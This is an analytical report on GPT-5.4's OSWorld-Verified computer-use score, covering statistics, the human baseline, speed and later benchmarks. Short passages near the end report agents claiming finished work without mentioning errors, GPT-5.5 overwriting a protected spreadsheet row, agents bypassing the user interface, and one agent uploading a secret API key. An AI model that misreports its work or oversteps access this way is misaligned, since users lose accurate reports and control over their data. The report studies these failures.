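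Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports the model's 72.7% as a first-attempt score. OpenAI reports a "success rate" for GPT-5.4 but doesn't give the number of attempts. It was probably one, as is usual for a single model.

### Frameworks and code

The framework around a model can matter as much as the model itself. By itself, o3 never scored above 23.0%, but it reached 56.0% inside Agent S2.5, an earlier Simular framework. Xie and colleagues explain that a framework commonly uses one model to plan and another to find where to click. For example, o3 could decide to open the Format menu, and a smaller model could locate the menu in the screenshot. This arrangement helps most when the planning model isn't good at clicking.

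Frameworks have also improved the scores of models that already click well. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.3% in Anthropic's own test, but reached 74.5% with HIPPO and 76.3% with VLAA-GUI, a framework from the University of California, Santa Cruz.

HIPPO and VLAA-GUI both let the model run code, which is an obvious advantage on tasks such as filling blank spreadsheet cells, but code can't fully explain their scores. Agent S3 also allows code, yet it scored 66.0% with Claude Opus 4.5 and one attempt per task, while UiPath's Screen Agent scored 67.1% with the same model and no code. The frameworks also differ in other ways, such as how they plan and check their work, so we can't tell from the leaderboard how much code contributes.

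Lenovo reached 74.5% with HIPPO by building a better system around a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.5, so the score doesn't show that the model itself was nearly as good as GPT-5.4. A company buying a finished agent may not care how much of the score comes from the model. But a developer choosing a model for their own harness needs to compare models under the same conditions.

### What OpenAI published about its test

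OpenAI says it ran the tests in its announcement at "xhigh" reasoning effort unless otherwise noted. This is GPT-5.4's highest setting, which lets the model reason the most before it acts. An agent running at a lower setting to save time or money may not reach 75.0%. OpenAI also ran the tests in a research environment, where results may differ slightly from those in ChatGPT.

The announcement doesn't state the step limit, screen size, number of runs, or version of the task files for OSWorld-Verified, or whether OpenAI used 361 or 369 tasks. No whole number of passes out of either total rounds to 75.0%, so OpenAI must have counted some partial credit or averaged several runs.

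Anthropic disclosed more about how it tested Claude Opus 4.6. It used the default settings, a 1080p screen and at most 100 action steps, and averaged the results of five runs. But nobody outside the two companies can tell whether GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were tested under equal conditions.

The official leaderboard of 7 August has no results for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.5. The newest OpenAI model listed on its own is o3, although GPT-5 appears as part of several frameworks. Claude Opus 4.6 isn't listed either, so a missing row isn't a sign that a score is wrong.

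Developers' own scores on the corrected test are usually close to the board's when both exist. Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the board lists 62.9%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures are 72.5% and 72.1%. This gives some reason to trust developers' figures, but both examples come from one company, and OpenAI's harness for GPT-5.4 could help the model more or less than the one XLANG Lab would use.

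### How large is the margin of error?

Even under identical conditions, a small lead can be due to chance. OSWorld-Verified is a sample of the many things people do on a computer, and a different sample of tasks would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error estimates how much the score would typically vary from one such sample to another.

Suppose GPT-5.4 has a probability *p* of passing a task drawn at random from a large pool of similar tasks. A single result, scored as 1 or 0, has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *n* independent results has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the standard error is the square root of that:

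√(0.75 × 0.25 / 361) ≈ 0.0228, or about 2.3 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 70.5% to 79.5%. Using all 369 tasks barely changes the interval. The true uncertainty may be somewhat larger, because the tasks aren't fully independent. For example, an agent that misunderstands LibreOffice Calc may fail several spreadsheet tasks for the same reason.

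GPT-5.4's score could also change if OpenAI repeated the same 361 tasks, because the model might choose a different menu or a website might load more slowly. Over ten runs of Agent S3 with GPT-5, each with one attempt per task, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Over five runs of Claude Opus 4.5, the standard deviation was 1.1 points.

For a single run, the 2.3 points already include run-to-run variation, so the two shouldn't be added. Averaging several runs, as Anthropic did, removes much of the luck between runs but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The board lists a standard deviation of 0.0 for most agents because they have only one run.

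If GPT-5.4's score varied as much between runs as that of Agent S3 with GPT-5, two runs would differ by about 1.7 points on average. HIPPO was half a point behind GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.3-Codex was one point behind. A second test could easily have put either ahead.

When two agents take the same tasks, counting the tasks that only one of them passed gives a more precise comparison. Suppose GPT-5.4 passed 22 tasks that GPT-5.3-Codex failed, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 18 that GPT-5.4 failed. GPT-5.4 would lead by four tasks, or 1.1 points, with a standard error of roughly √40 / 361, or 1.8 points. That lead would still be too small to show that GPT-5.4 was better. OpenAI hasn't published the results for individual tasks, so the real counts are unknown.

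The 2.3-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is also uncertain. GPT-5.4 would probably stay ahead if both companies repeated their tests, but a different set of tasks could reverse the order.

Chance can't explain the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The gap is nearly eight times the standard error of the difference, which would be about 3.5 points even if the two scores were independent. GPT-5.4 was much better than GPT-5.2 under whatever settings OpenAI used, but it may not have been any better than GPT-5.3-Codex.

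### Scores after March 2026

GPT-5.4 held the highest score for about six weeks at most. These are some of the main results that followed:

| Date | Agent | Developer's figure | Test makers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 79.6% | – |
| 17 April 2026 | OpenAPA with Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 78.3% |
| 20 April 2026 | Holo3 | – | 80.4% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | – |
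| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | – |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | – |
| 21 May 2026 | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 83.6% |
| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | – | 80.7% |
| 25 July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | – | 90.2% |
| 1 August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | – | 83.4% |
| 1 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | – | 86.0% |

The figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *Section 6*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's system card. *Claude Opus 4.8*, from gentic.news, gives that model's score and release month.

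OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, the direct successor to GPT-5.4, scored 3.7 points higher, a lead of about 13 tasks. Whether that is a clear improvement depends on how many tasks only one of the two models passed. If there were 40 such tasks, the lead would be about two standard errors, which is reasonable evidence that GPT-5.5 was better. If there were 80, the lead would be about one and a half standard errors, and luck would be a more plausible explanation.

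Holo3 was perhaps the more surprising result. H Company trained it specifically for computer use, and the version on the leaderboard has about 35 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It averaged 80.4% over two runs, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. A specialised model could therefore still match or beat OpenAI's and Anthropic's large general models on these tasks, even after OpenAI had moved computer use into its main model.

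Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% without a framework or separate code actions. Its 11-point lead over GPT-5.4 is nearly four times the standard error of the difference, so it's very unlikely to be due to chance, although the harnesses may have differed. GPT-5.4's 75.0% would have ranked twelfth on the full board of 7 August.

The top-scoring framework, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, also uses code. Its score of 90.2% is equivalent to failing about 35 tasks. Epoch AI found serious errors in about as many tasks, so a better agent may not be able to score much higher.

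XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 on 26 June 2026, and developers have begun to report scores on it instead. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, from September, gives 72.6% on the new test and no score for OSWorld-Verified. The two tests are very different, so the lower score doesn't mean that Astra is worse than GPT-5.4. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the new test's 108 long workflows. Astra's 72.6% is also a partial score, which counts the steps an agent gets right in tasks it doesn't finish. Epoch AI instead charts the share of tasks an agent completes in full. Steel.dev, which collects scores from both tests, warns readers not to compare them.

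Claude Opus 5 has scores on both tests, which allows a rough comparison. It scored 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified and 70.2% on the version of OSWorld 2.0 that OpenAI used, where it was 2.4 points below Astra. Astra would therefore probably score well above 75.0% on the older OSWorld-Verified.

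## Did GPT-5.4 outperform people?

GPT-5.4 scored 2.6 points higher on OSWorld-Verified than a group of students had scored on the original OSWorld two years earlier. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, and corrections made to the test between the two results probably made it easier. The students were also new to much of the software, so people who know the programs well would probably do better. Later agents have beaten the students' score by a much wider margin, and some now take about as long per task as the students did.

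### Where the 72.4% comes from

OpenAI wrote in its release post that GPT-5.4 was "surpassing human performance at 72.4%", and cited the 2024 OSWorld paper in a footnote. Xie and colleagues give the figure in that paper as 72.36%. They had computer science students attempt every task, and recorded how long each attempt took and whether the result was correct. The students had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or, according to the paper, the software. They had almost certainly seen Chrome, but an image editor such as GIMP may well have been new to most of them. The median time was 111.94 seconds, though a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more.

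The published percentages match whole numbers of passes, which suggests that each task counted once, as a single pass or failure:

| Task group | Tasks | Passes implied | Students' success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu itself | 24 | 18 | 75.00% |
| Office programs | 117 | 84 | 71.79% |
| Chrome, VLC and Thunderbird | 78 | 55 | 70.51% |
| VS Code and GIMP | 49 | 36 | 73.47% |
| Several applications together | 101 | 74 | 73.27% |
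| All tasks | 369 | 267 | 72.36% |

The students' results aren't an expert standard, since Xie and colleagues describe them as "individuals not familiar with the software". *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025), a study of how efficiently agents work, compares slow agents with "the couple of minutes a human expert might require", but the students also needed about two minutes. They weren't typical office workers either, since computer science students probably learn a new program faster than most people.

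### Could the lead be due to chance?

The lead is equivalent to about ten tasks out of 369. Each score has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(2.3² + 2.3²) ≈ 3.3 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from GPT-5.4 scoring about 4 points below the students to about 9 points above them, so the scores don't show which would do better on a new set of similar tasks.

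As with two agents, results for each task would allow a sharper test. Some tasks are hard for everybody, and a set with many of them lowers both scores without changing the gap much. The calculation above ignores this. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on the statistics of AI tests, shows how to correct for it by subtracting the part of the variation that both sides share:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

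Here A and B are the two sides' scores on the same task. Their covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the two sides tend to pass and fail the same tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired method whenever practical, because it is usually more precise and requires no extra testing.

If GPT-5.4 passed 17 tasks that the students failed, and the students passed 7 that GPT-5.4 failed, its ten-task lead would be about two standard errors. If those counts were 45 and 35, the same lead would be only slightly more than one standard error.

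The second case seems more likely, because people and agents often struggle with different tasks. Xie and colleagues found that the agents of 2024 had trouble erasing highlighting from a document, which people found easy, but did well at monitoring a processor for 30 seconds, which people found harder. GPT-5.4 is much better than those agents, but it would still be surprising if it failed almost exactly the same tasks as the students. OpenAI hasn't published its task-by-task results, so nobody outside the company can check this.

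GPT-5.4 wasn't the first agent to pass 72.4%, either. Claude Opus 4.6 and a few agentic frameworks had narrowly passed it by the end of February. *Agent Alpha* (2026), a paper from the same month, reports 77.29% for a framework that used GPT-5.2 and searched through alternative sequences of actions. GPT-5.4's 75.0% was therefore not the highest published score, though it was higher than any other single model's and any on the official leaderboard.

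Chance is a much weaker explanation for later systems' leads over the students. Claude Fable 5's 86.0% is 13.6 points above the students' score, or more than four standard errors. In November 2026, *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) reported 93.5% for a framework built around Claude Opus 5. The framework passed every task in GIMP, LibreOffice Writer and Ubuntu itself.

### People and GPT-5.4 took different versions

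The students took the original OSWorld, while GPT-5.4 took the version that XLANG Lab had corrected in July 2025. XLANG Lab reported no new human results when it released the corrected test, and still gave human performance as "~72% from our original study". More than a year later, *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents' speed, still used the 2024 figure. It seems nobody has published a human score for the corrected test.

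The corrections would probably have raised the students' score. For example, a student who joined two CSV files in a sensible but unexpected way might have failed the original task but passed the revised one. If the corrections had turned about ten of the students' 102 failures into passes, the students would have matched GPT-5.4.

Some of the corrections would not have helped the students' scores. Many dealt with websites that had changed after the students took the test. Xie and colleagues had also already fixed some faulty tasks discovered during the human study. If they rescored the students after those fixes, the later revision would have had fewer unfair failures to correct.

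Earlier models don't provide a good estimate of how the revision affected the difficulty for people, because one model's score rose after the revision and another's fell. The only reliable way to find out is to test a new group of people on the revised tasks.

The change of version matters less when comparing the students with the best later agents. To match Claude Fable 5, the students would have needed to pass about 50 more tasks, so faults that XLANG Lab later fixed would have had to cause roughly half of their failures.

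### Why did the students fail?

Xie and colleagues did not analyse the students' failures systematically. They mention only that people often made careless errors in repetitive work, such as copying and pasting or editing many spreadsheet cells. Epoch AI assumes that the other causes were ambiguous instructions, faulty tasks and low motivation.

The students' times provide some clues. Their success rates imply these results:

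| Time taken | Tasks | Failures implied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 minute | 106 | 16 | 84.91% |
| 1 to 3 minutes | 148 | 28 | 81.08% |
| More than 3 minutes | 115 | 58 | 49.57% |

More than half of the failures came from tasks that took over three minutes. Some of these tasks were long, but Epoch AI suspects that many of the longest times came from students learning unfamiliar software. Someone who has never used GIMP could spend ten minutes looking for a menu that a regular user would open in seconds.

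Unfamiliar software can't easily explain all of the students' failures, though. They did no better with Chrome, VLC and Thunderbird than with VS Code and GIMP, although they must have known Chrome. The two groups of tasks are too small to rule out a moderate difference, and problems with live websites may have affected some of the Chrome tasks.

Low motivation doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. Xie and colleagues also tested people under the same conditions on 100 tasks from WebArena, an earlier test of web browsing. The participants passed 88% of those tasks, with a median time of 35 seconds. They were evidently trying, though people may put less effort into longer tasks.

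Epoch AI reasons that ambiguous wording affected at most 28% of the tasks, since the students passed the other 72%. But the share could be higher, because a student could pass a task by correctly guessing what an ambiguous instruction meant.

A newer study suggests that many of the failures were genuine mistakes. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh et al., 2026) tested people with basic software skills on 300 unfamiliar tasks across six kinds of system, including Windows, Linux and phones. The researchers had checked that each scoring program accepted a correct solution and rejected wrong ones. People still averaged 77.3% overall and 74.6% on Linux. These tasks were longer than OSWorld's, but the results show that first-time users can fail about a quarter of a test even when its makers have checked the scoring carefully.

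### A novice, a regular user or a specialist?

The 72.4% human score is a reasonable standard for someone who needs help with an unfamiliar program. If a student who has never opened GIMP wants to remove the background from a photograph, GPT-5.4 might do about as well as the student would alone.

An employer would usually want to compare GPT-5.4 with people who regularly use the software. An accounts assistant who uses the same spreadsheet program every day knows where the menus are and what "the usual format" means. OSWorld has no score for people like this, but they would probably do better than the students on tasks in their own software.

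OSWorld-Human gives an idea of how much room there is for improvement. Abhyankar and colleagues had two computer science graduate students work out the steps for all 369 original tasks, then carry them out in OSWorld's virtual machine. The students passed every task. The test wasn't fair, because they could consult the forum posts behind the tasks and OSWorld's reference files, which can let someone match even a wrong expected answer. Still, a person with good instructions can clearly do far better than 72.4%.

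Testing people twice would help separate inexperience from other causes. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) does this for web tasks, with a "cold" pass rate for people's first attempt and a "warm" one after practice. On OSWorld-Verified, the cold score would update the 72.4% human score, and the warm score would be closer to what a regular user can do.

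Agents have compared badly with specialists. *OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with human experts on 113 tasks in programs such as GIMP, LibreOffice and Tableau, a data visualisation tool. The agents took 5 to 50 times as long, and their success rate fell to about 10% or less on the long tasks. The experts had a generous advantage because they had practised the same tasks beforehand, and the agents were probably older than GPT-5.4, which came out in the same month as the study. Even so, the study shows that an agent can come close to people on OSWorld and still be far behind someone who knows the job.

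Results also vary by operating system. On the Linux tasks in OS-Omni, GPT-6 Astra scored 89.6%, 15 points more than people. On macOS it scored 50.0%, while people scored 79.8%. Each system had only 48 tasks, so the smaller gap on Linux is less certain than the one on macOS. Shen and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.4, but the macOS results of this newer OpenAI model are a good reason not to assume that a score on Ubuntu applies to other operating systems.

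### Speed and effort

An OSWorld score doesn't measure speed, so an agent that needs 20 minutes to change a font can get the same score of 1 as an agent that needs 20 seconds. To find out what agents spend their time on, Abhyankar and colleagues ran Agent S2, then the leading open-source agent, on 37 OSWorld tasks with GPT-4.1 as its main model. The agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which they estimated would take a typical user less than 30 seconds. It took more than 40 minutes to set up a restricted user account.

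The agent spent 75% to 94% of its time waiting for the model to plan the next action or review the previous one, and very little of it clicking or taking screenshots. Later steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the agent sent the model a growing history of everything it had done.

The researchers also compared 16 agents with the graduate students' lists of steps. The leading agents used 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. To measure speed and success together, they gave less credit for a passed task the more extra steps the agent took, so passing a six-step task in 12 steps earned half a point. This scoring lowered Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 from 41.4% to 28.2%.

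It fell further, to 17.4%, when the researchers counted actions that need only one screenshot as a single step. Clicking on a box, typing a name and pressing Enter would be one step under this rule. Grouping reduced the average spreadsheet task from 13.6 steps to 5.9.

These agents date from June 2025 or earlier, and the best of them scored 42.5% on OSWorld, so their times can't be applied to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 can also group several actions into one reply, which the older agents mostly couldn't. In *Odysseys* (2026), a test of long web tasks, GPT-5.4 averaged 2.03 actions per reply, while Claude Opus 4.6 always returned one. *OpenComputer* (2026), which tests agents on desktop software, found that GPT-5.4 needed the fewest interactions of the agents it compared.

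An agent can use fewer interactions than a person and still be slower. In *Odysseys*, Claude Opus 4.6 took about 30 minutes for 100 steps, or about 18 seconds per step. At that pace, an agent would have to finish an OSWorld task in six steps to match the students' median time. *ComponentBench* (2026) tested agents on individual parts of an interface, such as menus and date pickers. The fastest setup used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and took 3.7 times as long as a person.

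OpenAI's release post doesn't list GPT-5.4's completion times on OSWorld-Verified. The company used the highest reasoning setting, so the model may have taken a long time to reach its 75.0% score.

Newer agents have largely closed the gap with the students. Aggarwal and colleagues timed agents on 50 tasks that they had chosen to represent the larger test. They started the clock when the agent received its instruction and stopped it when the agent finished or reached a limit:

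| Who | Reasoning setting | Score | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2024 | – | 72.4% | 112 seconds (median) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Low | 87.6% | 86 seconds (mean) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | 90.8% | 90 seconds (mean) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Highest | 91.6% | 127 seconds (mean) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low | 91.6% | 127 seconds (mean) |

The students' mean was probably well above 112 seconds, because a few very long tasks raise a mean much more than a median. So the fastest agents were probably quicker than the students on average, although the two groups did different numbers of tasks and different versions of them. The agents may still be slower than a regular user, who doesn't have to search for the right menu.

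Less reasoning doesn't always save time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task and scored 33.6% at its low reasoning setting, but took 268 seconds and scored 57.6% at medium. At the low setting, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations.

Agents can be much faster than people when one action replaces many clicks. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with paid workers across several occupations. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time and 96.4% fewer actions. Someone may still have to check the agent's work, which would use up part of the time saved.

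## Does the score predict performance on websites, office work and long tasks?

GPT-5.4's 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified gives a fair idea of how it handles short desktop tasks, but is a poor guide to other computer work. On a test that uses copies of everyday websites, GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.2 by only 1.9 points, compared with 27.7 points on OSWorld-Verified. The gap is largest for long tasks. In June 2026, models that had scored between 75% and 84% on OSWorld-Verified completed at most about a fifth of a set of tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. The best result on those tasks has since risen to 44%.

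### Websites

In its release post, OpenAI gave two other computer-use results for GPT-5.4, both from web browsing.

WebArena-Verified is a corrected version of WebArena, a test in which agents use working copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. According to *Work Agents* (2026), WebArena checks the agent's answer, the page it ended on or the state of the website, depending on the task. If the task is to cancel an order, for example, the scoring program can check whether the shop recorded the cancellation. On WebArena-Verified, GPT-5.4 completed 67.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 65.4%. Even if OpenAI used all 812 of WebArena's tasks, a difference that small could be due to chance.

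Online-Mind2Web tests agents on live websites instead of copies. GPT-5.4 completed 92.8% of the tasks using only screenshots. OpenAI compared this with 70.9% for the agent mode of ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser, and gave no figure for GPT-5.2. Because this compares a new model with an older product, some of the 21.9-point gain may come from the harness rather than the model.

GPT-5.4 gained almost 28 points over GPT-5.2 on OSWorld-Verified's desktop tasks but only 2 on WebArena-Verified. The most likely reason is that WebArena-Verified gave the models the DOM as well as screenshots, so GPT-5.2 could already find a button by its label and read a price as text. OSWorld-Verified depends on screenshots, and GPT-5.2 had no native training in using them to operate a computer. If inaccurate clicks were GPT-5.2's main problem on the desktop, better training and sharper images would prevent many failures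 there but few on a web page that the model could read as text.

GPT-5.2 failed more than a third of the tasks on WebArena-Verified, so there was room to improve. GPT-5.4 cut those failures by about 5%, compared with 53% on OSWorld-Verified. Most of the remaining web failures probably have some other cause, such as a misunderstood request or an answer in the wrong form.

Running both models on WebArena-Verified with screenshots alone would test this explanation. If it's right, GPT-5.2's score should fall much further than GPT-5.4's. The large gain on Online-Mind2Web, where GPT-5.4 had only screenshots, is weak support without a score for GPT-5.2. Until then, a developer whose agent already controls web pages through Playwright shouldn't expect a gain close to 28 points from switching models.

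The customer that uses agents on about 30,000 portals of homeowners' associations and property tax offices reported a much bigger improvement. In a statement that OpenAI published with the release, the customer said GPT-5.4 succeeded 95% of the time on the first attempt and 100% within three. Earlier computer-use models had succeeded about 73% to 79% of the time. The customer also said sessions were about three times as fast and used about 70% fewer tokens.

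The statement is part of OpenAI's promotion and omits how the customer judged success, but it does concern a real job. An agent would plausibly do better on this job than on OSWorld-Verified, because using property portals involves repeating much the same few operations.

If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of failure, all three would fail 0.0125% of the time (0.05³), or on about four portals in 30,000. That matches the reported 100% success within three attempts after rounding, so the failures may have been mostly bad luck, such as a page that loaded slowly. A second attempt helps only if a person or program notices that the first one failed.

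### Office work

GPT-5.4's main office results come from tests of finished files. In GDPval, a test of work from 44 occupations, a model produces a file such as a sales presentation or a hospital rota, and the score is how often the file matches or beats a professional's version. OpenAI also has an internal test of spreadsheets that a junior investment banker might build.

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 |
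|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 47.3% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| GDPval, wins or ties | 70.9% | 70.9% | 83.0% |
| Investment banking spreadsheets, mean score | 68.4% | 79.3% | 87.3% |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 26.7 points higher than GPT-5.2 on OSWorld-Verified but no higher on GDPval. GPT-5.4 then scored one point higher than GPT-5.3-Codex on OSWorld-Verified and 12.1 points higher on GDPval. OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 at a slightly lower reasoning setting on GDPval, which may account for a little of the gain. An employer could have learned almost nothing about the quality of these models' reports and spreadsheets from their OSWorld-Verified scores.

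The best evidence on office work done through the screen is Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026). The company, which compares AI models, gave agents 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. These programs draw much of their interface on a canvas, so the agents had to read screenshots and act through clicks and keystrokes. A program then checked each saved file item by item.

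GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%. The score averages partial credit, so it isn't the share of files that were perfect. Most of the lost points came from two tasks that involve following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 100% and Astra 99.9%. Artificial Analysis tried several ways of making the tasks harder but found none that was fair and also separated the top models on browser use.

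Five of the models, including Terra and Opus 5.5, lost no points to clicking, typing or saving. Misreading accounted for 48% to 100% of the points lost by each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined closely. If an agent misreads an amount on an invoice, the next screenshot won't reveal the error, as with the misread shelf numbers in the museum catalogue.

In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and didn't mention any limitation. Repeating the task is less useful here than it seems to have been on the property portals, because for Terra and three other models, between 29% and 54% of the losses came from items that the model got wrong on every attempt.

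Artificial Analysis also gave the models the same files with code tools and no browser. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher than in the browser and cost one-third to one-half as much. An attempt cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser for Terra, and $0.94 and $2.90 for Opus 5.5. On a set of longer banking tasks, using code cut Terra's cost by about 80%. A company that can give an agent the files therefore has little reason to have it operate Excel by clicking.

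These models are several releases newer than GPT-5.4, so the 98% figure is better evidence of what current models can do than of what GPT-5.4 could do in March.

### Jobs that take more than an hour

XLANG Lab designed *OSWorld 2.0*, the successor to OSWorld, around complete pieces of work. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, compared with about two minutes in the original. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, up from about 30.

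In one task, the agent has to file a travel expenses claim. It reads the company's guide, finds receipts in an email account, matches them to bank charges, recovers the employee's details from an old report and fills in an outdated web portal. A new email may change the claim while the agent is working. If the documents contradict each other, the agent should ask the user, who is simulated by another AI model. The lab hosts the 31 websites itself, which avoids the problems that changes to live sites caused in the older test.

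Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. Epoch AI explains that an agent completes a task only by passing all of them, while its partial score is the average share it passes. Suppose an agent files the expenses claim with one wrong account code and passes 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints. It earns 96% partial credit for a claim the accounts department would send back, and adds nothing to the completion rate.

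The lab's first results don't include GPT-5.4. The nearest match by OSWorld score is MiniMax M3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, which scored 75.2% on the older test, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues report in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026). Here it is beside some stronger models:

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, tasks fully completed | OSWorld 2.0, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 4.6% | 22.3% |
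| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 44.3% | 77.7% |

The older GPT-5.4 would probably score lower than GPT-5.5's 13.0%. In the last two rows, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 have almost the same OSWorld-Verified score, but Opus 5 completed more than twice as many of the long tasks.

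Opus 5's figures come from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard published by Snorkel AI, a partner in the project, and are the highest on it as of early December 2026. A second, lower entry for Opus 5, also at its highest reasoning setting, completed 31.4% of tasks and earned 68.3% partial credit. The leaderboard gives no reason for the difference. The lower entry is still well ahead of Opus 4.8.

Partial credit can even rank an agent above one that completes more tasks. Muse Spark 1.3 completed 39.3% of the tasks and earned 69.6% partial credit. Simular's agent Sai earned more partial credit, 73.0%, but completed only 28.25% of the tasks, according to Simular's figures, which Steel.dev lists. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% and earned 77.9% partial credit, but on modified tasks with modified grading.

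News reports sometimes confuse partial credit with finished tasks. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, took Sai's 73% to mean that agents could handle roughly three-quarters of the tasks without human intervention, but Sai had finished fewer than three in ten. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra, whose 72.6% is also partial credit, takes about 40 minutes per task. It may well be faster than a person, but someone would still have to correct a claim that it filed with the wrong account code.

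Models have similar room for improvement on other tests of professional work. Agents' Last Exam has more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 fields (Dong et al.). The highest pass rate Snorkel AI lists for the test's current version is 47.5%, by GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

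### Where the long jobs go wrong

XLANG Lab found that the agents could generally click and write code well enough, and more often failed because they lost track of what the task required. In a purchasing task, new chat messages changed the budget and the approved suppliers, but agents kept following the old rules. In other tasks, they submitted forms without checking them, sometimes after noticing a problem, or forgot details they had found hundreds of steps earlier.

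Some failures came from gaps in specialist knowledge. Given an engineering drawing of a bracket, agents built a 3D model that looked right but had the wrong geometry. Other failures came from timing. On a travel site with a moving pop-up, an agent would click where its screenshot showed the close button, but the button had already moved.

GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and APIs, more than any other model the lab analysed. This kept its cost to about $25 per task, compared with $72 for Opus 4.8, but the model sometimes damaged the file it was working on. In the purchasing task, it edited the spreadsheet's underlying data directly and overwrote a protected row. GPT-5.4 has the same training in mixing code with clicks, so developers might want to watch for similar file damage.

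The lab also looked for side effects, which the original OSWorld mostly ignored. One agent uploaded a software project without noticing that it contained a secret API key. In about a third of 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agent bypassed the interface a user would see.

Models clearly do worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, while none of the models the lab plotted completed any task longer than about 163 minutes. But length can't fully explain the low scores, because even 24% is far below what these models score on OSWorld-Verified. On 44.4% of the tasks that take people under half an hour, the models averaged less than 30% partial credit.

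OSWorld-Pro, by Wang and colleagues at Nvidia, divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals that the agent has to complete in order. For example, an agent might have to unpack an archive, open a picture from it, crop the picture and place it in a report. OSWorld would give the same zero to an agent that got stuck on the archive and one that got stuck on the last step, while OSWorld-Pro shows how far each one got.

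The researchers chose an AI judge using more than 67,000 human labels, which covered every step of a set of sample runs. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the human labels 94.1% of the time on whether a subgoal was complete, compared with 95.6% for a second person.

Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of the tasks, compared with its score of 83.4% on OSWorld. The highest-scoring model, Opus 4.8, did so in 77.7%, but a two-point difference is too small to mean much with 305 tasks. Both completion rates depend on an AI judge's assessment.

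Opus 5 does far better here than on OSWorld 2.0, probably because the tasks are shorter and less of the information they require is hidden. It needed an average of 76 steps, and the tasks don't change halfway through. MiniMax M3, however, fell from 75.2% on OSWorld to 28.9% here. It completed only 10.1% of tasks on versions of Linux and desktop layouts that OSWorld doesn't use, so part of its 75.2% may reflect familiarity with one desktop.

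The step-by-step labels help explain the drop. Only 39% of MiniMax M3's clicks brought it closer to a subgoal, compared with 89% of Opus 5's, and MiniMax M3 often narrowly missed the button. Most of the strong models found dragging and moving the pointer harder than clicking. Of these actions, 74% were useful for Opus 5 and 67% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even successful runs could include wasted steps. In one, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the task. When a subgoal was impossible, Opus 5 spent about 10 steps on it on average, while Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 40. Extra steps cost more for anyone paying by the token, but a pass rate doesn't count them.

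### How small errors add up

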